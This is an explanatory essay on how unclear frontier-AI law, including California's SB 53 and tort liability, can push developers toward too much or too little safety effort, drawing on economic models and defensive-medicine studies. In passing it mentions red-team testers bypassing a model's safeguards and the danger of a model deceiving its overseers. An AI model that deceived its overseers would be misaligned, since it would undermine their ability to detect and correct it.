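# How Unclear AI Rules Shape Safety Work: Defensive Overcompliance and Its Effects

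## What is defensive overcompliance, and why might it matter for AI safety?

Defensive overcompliance is extra caution that a person or company adopts to lower its legal risk but that does society more harm than good. The idea comes mostly from medicine, where doctors who fear lawsuits may order scans they would otherwise skip. Overcompliance can arise wherever people must act before they know what the law requires, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems are now in that position.

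Suppose a company has trained a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. This skill helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. The company has added safeguards that make the model refuse to assist attackers, and has paid outside specialists to spend two weeks trying to bypass them. The specialists succeeded twice, and engineers closed both gaps. The model is due for release in two weeks. The law requires "reasonable" care, and the company must decide whether to test for another month.

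The answer isn't settled. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a similar case, in which a developer releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing American law, because negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. It is less clear how a court would measure that care for a general-purpose model. The court would look at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice, but the industry is a handful of companies that are also guessing what reasonable care requires.

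The company could run the extra month of tests because its engineers suspect a third gap. It could pay a second firm to repeat tests the model has already passed, because a signed report would look good to a jury. It could remove all the security features, which would disappoint the hospital that wanted to use them to find flaws in its own network. Or it could release the model on time and hope that nothing goes wrong.

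This company is a frontier developer, one that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples. California's 2025 statute SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on large developers, those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The specialists' two weeks of attacks are a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, but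 mostly lets them decide how much danger is too much.

### Unclear in what way?

A developer faces legal uncertainty when it has to act without knowing what a rule means, whether the rule will survive, or how anyone will enforce it. People tend to call the rule "vague" in all three cases, though they call for different responses.

The uncertainty in the example is about meaning. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, which fix the required conduct in advance, from standards, such as "drive carefully", which leave a court or regulator to judge the conduct afterwards. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly rule-like duty. Under an act that the governor signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The first version of New York's frontier law contained a standard, which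 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The legislature has since removed that prohibition, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have put negligence language into statute; an article in Lawfare quotes its "duty to take reasonable care".

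The difference is one of degree. A developer in Illinois can know that it needs an audit without knowing how deep the audit has to go. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses exact numbers (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident), but the risk must also be "foreseeable" and "material", which are standards. Negligence suits add more open questions. Plaintiffs have alleged duties to test a system for each particular use and to train its users, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the courts will have to settle whether any such duty exists.

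A legislature can reduce this kind of doubt with a safe harbour, a promise that anyone who follows specified steps will not be liable, or will count as having complied. SB 53 has a small safe harbour that lets a developer satisfy one part of the law by including the required facts about a new model in a longer document, such as the model card it would publish anyway.

A developer may also understand a law but not know whether it will still exist next year. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) gives the recent history. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it. A bill now before Congress, the FRONTIER Act,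 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, although one of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to stand. A company that hires staff for the Illinois audit today does not know whether Congress will leave that requirement in place.

Enforcement is also hard to predict. In Illinois, only the state attorney general can bring a case, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million. A developer can't tell from these maximums how often officials will investigate, or over what. The fines are also small for companies that, with their cloud partners,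 are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that feared only the fine would have little reason to overcomply, but a negligence verdict after a serious accident or the loss of customers could cost far more.

### Defensive practice and overcompliance

Positive defensive practice means adding tests, steps or records mainly to protect oneself legally. Examples are a doctor who orders a scan for back pain, expecting to find nothing, and an AI company that pays a second firm to repeat tests mainly to get a signed report. Negative defensive practice means avoiding people, products or activities for the same reason. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, gives the example of an emergency physician who would rather not ask about elder abuse in front of an assertive relative. A comparable AI example is a company that removes its security features. Medical writers also call the two kinds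 assurance behaviour and avoidance behaviour. The chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful conduct for fear that a court might find it unlawful, is closely related to the negative kind. An example would be a safety researcher who decides not to publish a test result because a lawyer might later quote it.

Medicine has no agreed definition of defensive practice, as the MPS Foundation complained in 2025. One disagreement that matters here is whether a practice can be defensive if it significantly benefits patients. PSNet's *Defensive Medicine*, on a US government patient safety site, counts only practices that may protect the doctor "without significant benefit to patients". The Office of Technology Assessment, a former congressional research agency, considered only motive. Under its definition, which Katz quotes, doctors act defensively when they order or avoid something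 "primarily (but not solely)" because of concern about liability.

Katz also tells a story that shows how the two definitions differ. A physician missed an abscess near a patient's spine and settled the resulting lawsuit for $400,000. Years later, the same physician saw another patient with back pain and an infected leg, had little concern that an abscess was the cause, and ordered an MRI scan almost entirely out of fear of litigation. The scan showed an abscess, and the patient had surgery and did well. The scan was plainly defensive under the second definition but hardly so under the first, since it helped the patient a great deal.

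The second definition is more useful because it allows for a precaution taken for selfish reasons to be beneficial, and leaves the benefit to be investigated. One scan that happens to find a problem doesn't settle whether such scans are worth ordering. That also depends on how many scans found nothing, what they cost, and what harm they did.

Overcompliance means taking more precautions, or giving up more activity, than is worth the cost to society, in order to lower one's legal risk. Companies sometimes use the term for anything beyond the legal minimum, but that minimum can be too low. Suppose another month of testing costs a company $2 million and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a computer worm that does $1 billion of damage. The testing prevents $10 million of damage on average, so it isn't overcompliance, even if a lawyer suggested it and no statute required it.

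It may seem odd that a company would pay for caution that protects nobody else. Antoci, Fiori Maccioni and Russu (2016), in *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation*, set out the logic in a simple game. They assume that defensive treatment leaves the chance of an accident exactly where it was, and lowers only the doctor's chance of losing in court. The doctor then gains from it whenever

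p × l × (q₀ − q₁) × S > the extra cost of the defensive step,

where p is the chance of an accident, l the chance that the victim sues, q₀ and q₁ the chances of losing the suit without and with the defensive step, and S the difference to the doctor between losing and winning. With invented figures for the AI company, let the chance of an accident be 1%, the chance of a suit 50%, and the sum at stake $100 million, and let a thick file of reports cut the chance of losing from 60% to 20%. The file is worth $200,000 to the company. It makes no accident less likely.

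### Where the effort can end up

In the best case, engineers use the extra month to find and close the third gap, which lowers the risk. It matters little to the people the worm would have harmed whether the work was done out of conscience or on lawyers' advice.

Another possibility is what sociologists of law call symbolic compliance, meaning policies, offices and documents that signal obedience without changing the conduct the law is aimed at. Some documents are useful, however. A written record of how the specialists broke through may be the only way the next team of engineers learns of it. Documentation becomes a problem when it accumulates and nobody tests, fixes or delays anything because of it.

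Displacement, the movement of limited safety effort from more dangerous hazards to those that the law makes visible, is harder to see. A company has only so many people who can do this work, and the engineers who spend a month answering the second firm's questions might otherwise have checked whether the model can deceive its overseers, a danger much less likely to end up before a jury. Displacement can happen even when every individual measure does some good. It also matters more in AI than it might elsewhere because, as Ramakrishnan points out, society relies heavily on the developers themselves to discover and understand the risks.

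Unclear law can also lead a company to undercomply, which means taking less precaution than is worth its cost to society. Economists have modelled the conditions under which unclear law produces overcompliance or undercompliance. A developer may undercomply because it expects the statute to be struck down or repealed, or because it considers the fine trivial. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that damages give a company no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could ever pay. The same company can overcomply and undercomply at once, for example by documenting one hazard in great detail and another not at all.

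Deciding which of these has happened in a given case takes three questions.

1. Would the developer have taken the measure without the law?
2. Does the measure lower expected harm, that is, the chance of each harm multiplied by its size?
3. What would the same effort have achieved elsewhere?

The first is easy to misjudge from dates alone. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it may not be why they do so. In the findings at the head of the act, the legislature describes the major developers as having already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. Even that does not quite show that law had no influence on the frameworks, since developers already faced negligence liability. The comparison has to be with what developers would have done without some particular law.

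The second question is about the odds at the time of the decision, so we can't answer it by pointing to the lucky MRI. The third question is needed because a measure can pass the second and still take effort away from work that would reduce harm more. Suppose that the repeat tests cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in 100,000, and that the same engineers could have cut it by one in 1,000 by working on security against theft of the model. The tests lower expected harm by $10,000, but the security work would have lowered it by $1 million. Nobody can measure real AI risks this precisely, and in practice the answer will often be a rough ranking, but that is enough to notice when effort has gone to the less useful measures.

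### Why motive is hard to see

Calling an act "defensive" is a claim about why a company did it, which none of the three questions directly addresses. Motive is hard to identify because fear of lawsuits, care for a reputation and real concern can all lead to the same act. The medical article *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* lists the aims of assurance behaviour as reducing bad outcomes, deterring patients from suing, and persuading the legal system that the doctor met the standard of care. A single scan can serve all three aims. Katz also lists money, self-image and the wish to avoid conflict as influences on a doctor's decision, and Antoci and colleagues mention that some doctors will give up income for their patients' welfare.

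A company's motives can be harder to identify than a doctor's because a company is made up of many people. The engineers may want an extra month of safety work because they are worried, the lawyers because they want a record of it, and the sales staff because a bank has asked for it. There may be no fact about whose reason the company acted on. Companies also have reasons to misdescribe their motives. A company lobbying against a law will be inclined to blame all its safety costs on that law, while one courting cautious customers will prefer to attribute the same costs to principle.

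Statistics do not easily solve this problem. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* describes a plan to look for defensive practice in Florida's hospital records and malpractice claims. The agency dropped the plan because the data did not let it control for other factors that affect how often doctors use a procedure. Instead, it relied heavily on asking physicians how they would treat patients described to them. The agency had a whole state's hospitals to study, while anyone studying frontier AI has only a handful of companies, most of whose deliberations are private.

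It is fair to call a measure defensive when there is direct evidence of a legal motive, such as an internal memo or a plain statement from the people who made the decision. Without that evidence, the label is an inference and its grounds should be stated. Timing can be one of those grounds. If a company drops a practice soon after a law lapses, and nothing else has changed, the law was probably the reason for the practice. If the practice continues, the company may have wanted it anyway, or may not have got round to stopping it.

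## When does unclear law produce too much caution, and when too little?

Economists avoid having to determine a company's motives by assuming that it wants only profit, then work out what it would do under unclear law. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that such a company may take too much care or too little, depending mainly on how unclear the law is and how much the company must pay for breaking it.

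### The model

Let x be how risky a company's conduct is. In Calfee and Craswell's example, a railway's engines throw sparks that can set fire to nearby fields, and x rises if the railway runs more trains or spends less on catching sparks. For an AI developer, x would rise with less testing, weaker safeguards or a wider release. B(x) is the company's benefit, and L(x) is the average harm to everyone else. Each extra bit of risk adds less to the company's benefit than the one before, and more to the harm.

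Society does best at the level x* where a little more risk would add as much harm as benefit. At that level B′(x*) = L′(x*), where B′ and L′ are the rates at which benefit and harm grow with x. A company that stays below x* is overcomplying, and one that goes above it is undercomplying.

Suppose the law sets a limit on x, and a company that exceeds it pays for all the harm it does. If everyone knew the limit was x*, the company would choose exactly x*. It would gain nothing by being more careful, since it already pays nothing at x*. If it took more risk, it would have to pay for all the harm, which would outweigh the extra benefit.

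Now suppose that the company has to act before it knows where a court will put the limit. F(x) is the chance that the court puts it below x and so finds the company liable. The company chooses x to maximise

B(x) − F(x)L(x).

A little more risk changes this amount by B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x). At x* the benefit and the harm grow at the same rate, so we can replace B′ with L′ and get

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

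The company undercomplies if the result is positive, because it gains by going past x*, and overcomplies if the result is negative, because it gains by stopping short of x*.

The expression [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) is the part of any added harm that the company expects its victims to bear, because a court may decide that the company did nothing wrong. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, gives the example of a driver who could prevent $6 of expected harm by slowing down, at a cost of $4 in lost time. If she has a 50% chance of being held liable, slowing down saves her $3 in expected liability, so she doesn't do it.

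The expression F′(x*)L(x*) is what the company loses by making liability more likely, where F′ is how fast the chance of liability grows with risk and L is the full amount the company would owe. Taking slightly more care reduces the harm a little and also improves the company's chance of owing nothing, so the company will take that care even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. The doctor in Antoci and colleagues' game had only the incentive to avoid liability, since defensive treatment there prevented no harm.

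### An AI developer with an unclear limit

In an invented example, a developer earns B = 40x − 10x² and causes harm of L = 10x², both in millions of dollars. At x = 0 it releases nothing. With no law it would choose x = 2, where it earns 40 and causes 40 in harm. Marginal earnings, B′ = 40 − 20x, equal marginal harm, L′ = 20x, at x* = 1, where the developer earns 30 and causes 10 in harm.

Suppose its lawyers think the legal limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25. Within that range, F(x) = 2x − 1.5. At x* the chance of liability is 50%, and the formula gives 0.5 × 20 − 2 × 10 = −10, so the developer will be too cautious. To find out how cautious, we maximise

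40x − 10x² − (2x − 1.5)10x² = 40x + 5x² − 20x³.

The slope of this is 40 + 10x − 60x², which reaches zero at about x = 0.90. The developer still faces a 31% risk of liability at that point, but reducing the risk further would cost more than it would save.

If the limit could instead be anywhere between 0 and 2, F(x) = x/2. The formula gives 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = +5, so the developer will be too lax. The developer maximises 40x − 10x² − 5x³, whose slope, 40 − 20x − 15x², is zero at about x = 1.10.

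The lawyers' average guess is 1 in both cases, which is correct, but lowering x reduces the developer's risk of liability more when the range of possible limits is narrower. When the limit lies between 0.75 and 1.25, a reduction of 0.1 cuts the chance of liability by 20 percentage points. When it lies between 0 and 2, the same reduction cuts the chance by only 5 points.

So caution can rise and then fall as uncertainty grows. If the limit lies between 0.95 and 1.05, the developer stays at 0.95, where it is sure to be safe. If the limit lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the two incentives cancel and the developer picks 1. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, found a similar pattern when he re-ran one of Calfee and Craswell's simulations, in which the best level of risk for society was 500. With almost no uncertainty, when the standard deviation (the spread of possible limits) was 1,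 the company chose 497. It chose 407 when the standard deviation was 100, 500 when it was 400, and 626 when it was 1,000.

Schwartz concludes that unclear law generally produces too much caution unless judges' and juries' views vary a great deal. Raskolnikov is even more sceptical about undercompliance. In the simulation just described, companies became too lax only when the law was so unclear that even the most reckless conduct had at least a one-in-ten chance of passing as lawful, and he finds that degree of uncertainty implausible. But he has in mind fields such as tax, where lawyers can usually agree that some conduct is clearly lawful and some clearly isn't. They have much less basis for agreeing on how much testing a frontier model needs.

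The model also leaves out differences between companies. *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) shows that some uncertainty can do good when companies gain different amounts from the same risky act.

### What a company in breach has to pay

So far the developer has paid for all the harm if a court finds it in breach. Under incremental liability, it pays only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, which is L(x) − L(z) if z is the legal limit. It then owes almost nothing for a slight breach, so being a little more careful no longer avoids a large payment, and F′(x*)L(x*) drops out of the formula. The remaining term, [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*), is never negative, so a company may undercomply under this rule but won't overcomply. The developer in the example chooses 1.13 if the limit lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and 1.24 if it lies between 0 and 2.

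Schwartz explains the logic with an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. An owner has to build a fence to protect passers-by from cricket balls. The best height is ten feet, but the courts wrongly demand eleven. If the owner builds to ten feet, he is liable only for injuries from balls that the eleventh foot would have stopped. That foot costs more than the injuries it would prevent, so he builds to ten feet and pays for those injuries.

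It is unclear which rule courts follow. Schwartz finds incremental liability persuasive in principle, but suspects that courts use it mainly when they can tell which injuries proper care would have prevented. That is easy with cricket balls, but it would be hard to tell whether another month of testing would have stopped a particular criminal from using a model to write a computer worm. If a court ignored this question and held the developer liable for all the harm, developers would have a reason to overcomply. If it required victims to prove that more testing would have prevented their injuries, many would fail, and developers would have a reason to undercomply.

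Under a fixed fine, everyone in breach pays the same amount K, and the slope at x* becomes L′(x*) − K × F′(x*). Calfee and Craswell derive the best fine by setting this slope to zero, which gives $10 million if the limit lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and $40 million if it lies between 0 and 2.

However, that formula only makes *small* changes in risk unprofitable. With a limit between 0.75 and 1.25 and a $10 million fine, the developer expects to make $25 million at x = 1, since it earns $30 million and has a 50% chance of paying the fine. If it ignores the law and chooses x = 2, it earns $40 million and keeps $30 million after the fine. Once the fine exceeds about $15.6 million, the developer switches to x = 0.75, the lowest the limit could be. No fixed fine would get it to choose x = 1. A statutory maximum, such as the $1 million in SB 53, works much like a fixed fine for any breach serious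 enough to reach it.

The table shows how much risk the developer takes under each arrangement. Higher numbers mean more risk, and the best level for society is 1.

| What the developer pays if in breach | Limit between 0.75 and 1.25 | Limit between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Only the harm beyond the legal limit | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| A fixed fine of $10 million | 2.00 | 1.75 |
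| A fixed fine of $40 million | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| All the harm, but only half of breaches come to light | 1.07 | 1.33 |

Some duties are all or nothing, such as hiring an auditor. Schwartz describes a separate group of models for these duties, in which compliance weakens both when officials penalize developers that comply and when they fail to penalize those that don't. If the penalty for skipping an audit is $1 million, and a developer has an 80% chance of paying it without an audit and a 10% chance of paying it by mistake with one, the audit reduces its expected penalty by $700,000. If officials become less accurate and the chances change to 60% and 30%, the reduction falls to $300,000, and a developer that cared only about the penalty would no longer buy a $500,000 audit.

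### Weak enforcement and harms too large to pay for

The last row of the table shows the effect of weak enforcement. If only half of all breaches are detected, however serious they are, a developer that would have been too cautious, at 0.90, becomes slightly too lax, at 1.07. If only a tenth are detected, the figure rises to about 1.82.

The traditional remedy is to divide the damages by the chance of punishment, so a company with a 50% chance of paying owes double. Calfee and Craswell show that this makes damages too high when the law's meaning is uncertain and the company pays for all the harm. In the example with a limit between 0.75 and 1.25, the developer has a 50% chance of liability at x*, but the right damages are two thirds of the harm, because fear of paying for all of it already makes the developer too careful.

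Weak enforcement may matter less in practice than it does in these models. Raskolnikov's model predicts that companies will evade the law if the chance of scrutiny is below about 10%. He admits that this is wrong about tax. The chance of an audit is often far lower, and the penalties are much too small to make up for it, yet many sophisticated taxpayers stay well within the law.

A company that cannot pay for the harm it does can lose no more than it owns, so it is in nearly the same position as one that faces a fixed fine. Uncertainty that would make a richer company too careful can therefore make it reckless. Suppose the developer has only $12 million. If the limit is clearly 1, it obeys, because obeying leaves it with $30 million, while going to x = 2 would earn it $40 million and cost it $12 million, leaving $28 million. If the limit lies between 0.75 and 1.25, its best careful choice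 is worth only about $25.5 million, because it may be liable anyway. So it goes to x = 2 and does $40 million of harm, most of which it will never pay for.

Many economists have thought that insolvency does less damage under negligence, where a careful company owes nothing, than under strict liability, where a company pays however careful it was. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that this is wrong in most cases. For the developer with $12 million, negligence has this advantage only as long as the developer knows how much care the law requires.

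### Risk-averse companies

The calculations above assume that the developer cares only about its average loss, so that a 10% chance of losing $100 million is no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. A risk-averse developer would prefer the certain loss. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion increases the incentive to overcomply when a company in breach pays for all the harm.

Investors who own shares in many companies can ignore the risks of any one of them, but the people who run a company often can't. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, mention that a company might act as if it were risk-averse because its managers impose their own preferences, it is short of cash, or it wants to avoid bankruptcy.

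Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, argues that people stay further from the legal line when they don't know where it is. This mostly doesn't trouble him because he is writing about criminal law, and few crimes are similar to useful activities. Risky AI development is often similar to useful work, as with a model that finds flaws in software.

Risk aversion can also offset the tendency of potential insolvency to reduce care. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that under strict liability, some people who might be unable to pay damages in full will spend more on care than some who could. A developer whose managers fear losing the company may therefore be very careful about a disaster that would bankrupt it. But once damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, the managers have no further financial reason to care how much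 larger they are.

### Penalties that rise with the gravity of the breach

Regulators often go after the worst offenders first, and some penalties grow with how far a company fell short of what it should have done. Baker and Raskolnikov study both arrangements, which have the same mathematics. Their example is an animal feedlot that must decide how much waste to capture without knowing how much pollution the regulator will consider "significant".

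Suppose the feedlot captures 50% of its waste and pays $100,000 for every percentage point by which it falls short. If the regulator is equally likely to demand 40% or 60%, the feedlot expects to pay $500,000. If the possible demands are 20% and 80%, it expects to pay $1.5 million, though the average demand hasn't changed, because it pays more if the regulator is stricter but gets nothing back if the regulator is more lenient.

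Baker and Raskolnikov measure how much unclear law costs companies, not how careful it makes them. In reviewing earlier work, they note that unclear law leads to too *little* care when penalties rise gradually from zero, as under incremental liability. A penalty that rose much faster than the harm could still produce too much care. A developer can therefore be worse off because a law is vague and still undercomply with it.

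Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which three quarters of 2,580 businesses said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on what tax planning is acceptable. This fits their theory, although the businesses didn't have to pay higher taxes to say so. The survey doesn't show that those businesses were being too careful, just as lobbying for clearer rules doesn't show that an AI company is being too careful.

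In their model, other kinds of uncertainty don't harm a company that cares only about averages. If it doesn't know whether officials will inspect 10% or 30% of sites, it acts as if they will inspect 20%. By that logic, a developer should worry more about what "reasonable" means than about how often an attorney general will investigate. A company can even gain from vague law if it needs advance approval from a regulator who approves only plans comfortably within the law. Vaguer law makes it more likely that the regulator will read it very leniently, and a strict reading only leads to the refusal the company would probably have received anyway.

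### How legal advice changes the picture

Companies' lawyers tell them what the law probably means, and Raskolnikov thinks this advice tends to become more permissive over time. One reason is that lawyers who talk to each other settle on a common reading of a vague term and become too confident in it. In one of his simulations, a company takes a position that has a 63% chance of being lawful, but the chance would be 98% if the lawyers' confidence were justified.

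The other reason is pressure from clients. Some American tax rules apply only if a company transfers "substantially all" of its assets. Lawyers might begin by advising, with some reservations, that 80% is enough. If the tax authority doesn't object, they come to treat 80% as certainly enough, and start approving somewhat less. Raskolnikov calls this a one-way ratchet, because clients always want the cheaper reading and nobody argues for a stricter one. In a deliberately extreme example, he calculates that the chance of a company's position surviving a challenge falls from 91% to 19% without any change in the law.

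He admits that this account is somewhat speculative and rests on his time in private practice and conversations with other lawyers. If it holds for AI, overcompliance should be greatest when a law is new and should fade if regulators say nothing. For example, two weeks of outside testing might become the accepted amount because nobody had objected to it, and the accepted amount might later fall to ten days in the same way. Regulators can interrupt this process by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it is still unclear. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave such a reminder when it warned companies not to assume that an accounting error below 5% was too small to matter.

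### Minor harms and catastrophes

These models predict overcompliance when a company can pay for the harm, victims can trace it and will sue, a breach brings a large bill all at once, and opinions about the required care vary only moderately. Many of the less serious harms from AI could fit that description, such as a customer-service chatbot revealing a few hundred customers' private records. Courts have seen leaks of records before, the victims know who leaked them, and the damages would not bankrupt a large developer. Schwartz adds that victims sue only if they expect to recover more than the suit will cost them, so a company may take extra care to make suing not worthwhile. But if each victim has lost only a few dollars, perhaps nobody will sue, and the prediction reverses.

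For catastrophes, most of the conditions encourage undercompliance. The damage could exceed everything the company owns, statutory fines are small by comparison, and victims can't sue before the catastrophe happens. Nobody knows what level of risk a court would accept.

According to Calfee and Craswell, undercompliance is also likely when the best level of care removes almost all of the risk. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, and the best a developer can sensibly do is reduce its chance to one in a million. The expected harm is then $1 million. Suppose also that the highest risk a court would tolerate is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 100 in a million. At one in a million, the developer has a 1% chance of liability if the disaster happens, and an expected bill of $10,000. If it lets the risk double, the expected harm rises by $1 million, but its expected bill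 rises by only $30,000, even assuming it could pay the full $1 trillion.

The prediction about catastrophes is tentative. Managers may be risk-averse or may not want to cause a disaster, and the models leave out conscience. Some precautions against minor harms, such as better security, also make catastrophes less likely, though the same staff may have to choose between working on minor harms and working on catastrophes. The models are also poorly tested. Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was no evidence about how often courts get the required care wrong, or about how people respond to those errors.

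## Do doctors who fear lawsuits make patients safer?

Medicine is the best test of these models, because economists have spent decades measuring how doctors respond to the threat of malpractice suits. A patient who sues has to show that the doctor's care fell below professional standards and caused an injury. A doctor who skips a scan often has to guess how a court would later judge that decision, much like the AI company deciding whether to test for another month.

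### How much defensive medicine there is

Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in 2003, and nine in ten of those in six high-risk specialties said they practised defensively, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access To Medical Care* (2005). In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of neurosurgeons in the US, 72% said they ordered imaging solely to protect themselves, and 66% said they consulted other doctors for the same reason.

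These figures show how many doctors practise defensive medicine, but not how often. A surgeon who orders one needless scan a year can truthfully report practising it. The Pennsylvania survey also took place while doctors were unsure whether they could get or afford insurance, according to Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*. Sage and Underhill write in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* that medical societies were then warning that doctors would leave unless legislatures curbed lawsuits. Some respondents may therefore have wanted the problem to look large. Estimates of how much care is defensive are much lower. Katz cites an estimate that 2.9% of hospital inpatient costs are purely defensive and a further 10.1% are partly defensive.

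Economists prefer to study how doctors behave when the threat of a lawsuit changes. Many American states have capped damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. If fear of lawsuits drives up spending, spending should fall after a state adopts a cap. In 1996, Kessler and McClellan found that caps lowered hospital spending by 4–5% for heart patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, with no sign that more of them died or had to return to hospital.

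Paik, Black and Hyman later challenged this result in work summarised in the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*. With similar statistical controls, they found a similar drop in spending, but it shrank almost to zero when they added more controls. They also found that in nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005, hospital spending did not change significantly and Medicare's spending on doctors' services rose by 4–5%.

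One possible reason doctors did more when they had less to fear is that some had been avoiding risky procedures and difficult patients, and the caps made them more willing to take these on. Another is that the threat of a suit had been restraining doctors who earned money from each procedure. Total spending therefore combines positive and negative defensive practice, which could cancel out. Paik and colleagues did not look at which treatments changed, so they can't tell whether either explanation is right.

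Some doctors also seem to avoid places where the legal risk is high. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, report that several studies, though not all, found that the number of doctors rose after caps on damages. One study found that the number rose in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in those with a low risk, as we would expect if the caps were responsible.

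Caps are a weak test of how doctors respond to liability because they limit only one part of the award, and the patient can still sue. They also leave the standard of care as unclear as it was. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a cap would reduce what the doctor pays for a breach without changing the chance that a court finds one.

### Patients who cannot sue

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, studied a setting in which doctors face no threat of a suit from some patients. The US military treats its personnel at hospitals on its bases and also pays for care at civilian hospitals. Active-duty patients whom military doctors treat on a base can't sue the doctor or the government for malpractice, but they can sue if they go to a civilian hospital. Their families and retired personnel can sue in either place.

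Comparing active-duty patients on and off base isn't enough, because base hospitals may be cheaper for reasons unrelated to the law. Frakes and Gruber used the other patients to measure that difference. The figures below are invented to show how the method works.

| Average cost of a hospital stay | On a base | At a civilian hospital | Saving on base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patients | $9,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
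| Families and retired personnel | $9,500 | $10,000 | $500 |

Families and retired personnel can sue whether they are treated on or off base, so doctors' immunity from lawsuits can't explain why their care costs $500 less on base. Care for active-duty patients costs $1,000 less on base. The additional $500 reduction, which is 5% of the civilian cost, is the estimated effect of immunity.

This method could still overstate the savings from immunity if active-duty patients with complicated illnesses were especially likely to use civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber could check for this because the military closed several base hospitals during the years they studied. After a closure, many active-duty patients who would have gone to the base hospital had to go to a civilian one, where they could sue. The closure, rather than the severity of their illness, made them switch.

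Both methods gave an effect of about 5%. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients fared worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions, though they call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

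The result may not carry over exactly to other hospitals. Military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people. The true effect of liability could also be larger than 5%, because doctors on a base treat families, who can sue, and may order the same tests for everyone out of habit.

So nine in ten doctors could practise defensively even if liability adds only about 5% to the cost of hospital care. Defensive medicine seems to be common, modest in total cost, and concentrated in testing.

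Caesarean sections are a standard example of defensive medicine, but the evidence on them is mixed. In a later study of the same military hospitals, Frakes and Gruber found that immunity increased caesareans, with no detectable effect on mothers or babies. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted findings on how legal reforms affected caesareans and other intensive procedures in childbirth. Ten showed a decrease, ten showed an increase, and 30 showed no clear effect. An obstetrician might see surgery as protection against a lawsuit or as one more thing that could go wrong, so it's hard to know in advance whether operating is the defensive choice.

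Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on non-economic damages reduce some kinds of care, such as heart procedures and antibiotic prescriptions, generally without harming patients. They found no clear pattern after caps in diagnostic testing, where the military study found its largest effect. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from limits on lawsuits. But the review includes the findings of higher Medicare spending, which count against its general conclusion that caps save money.

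### What patients gain

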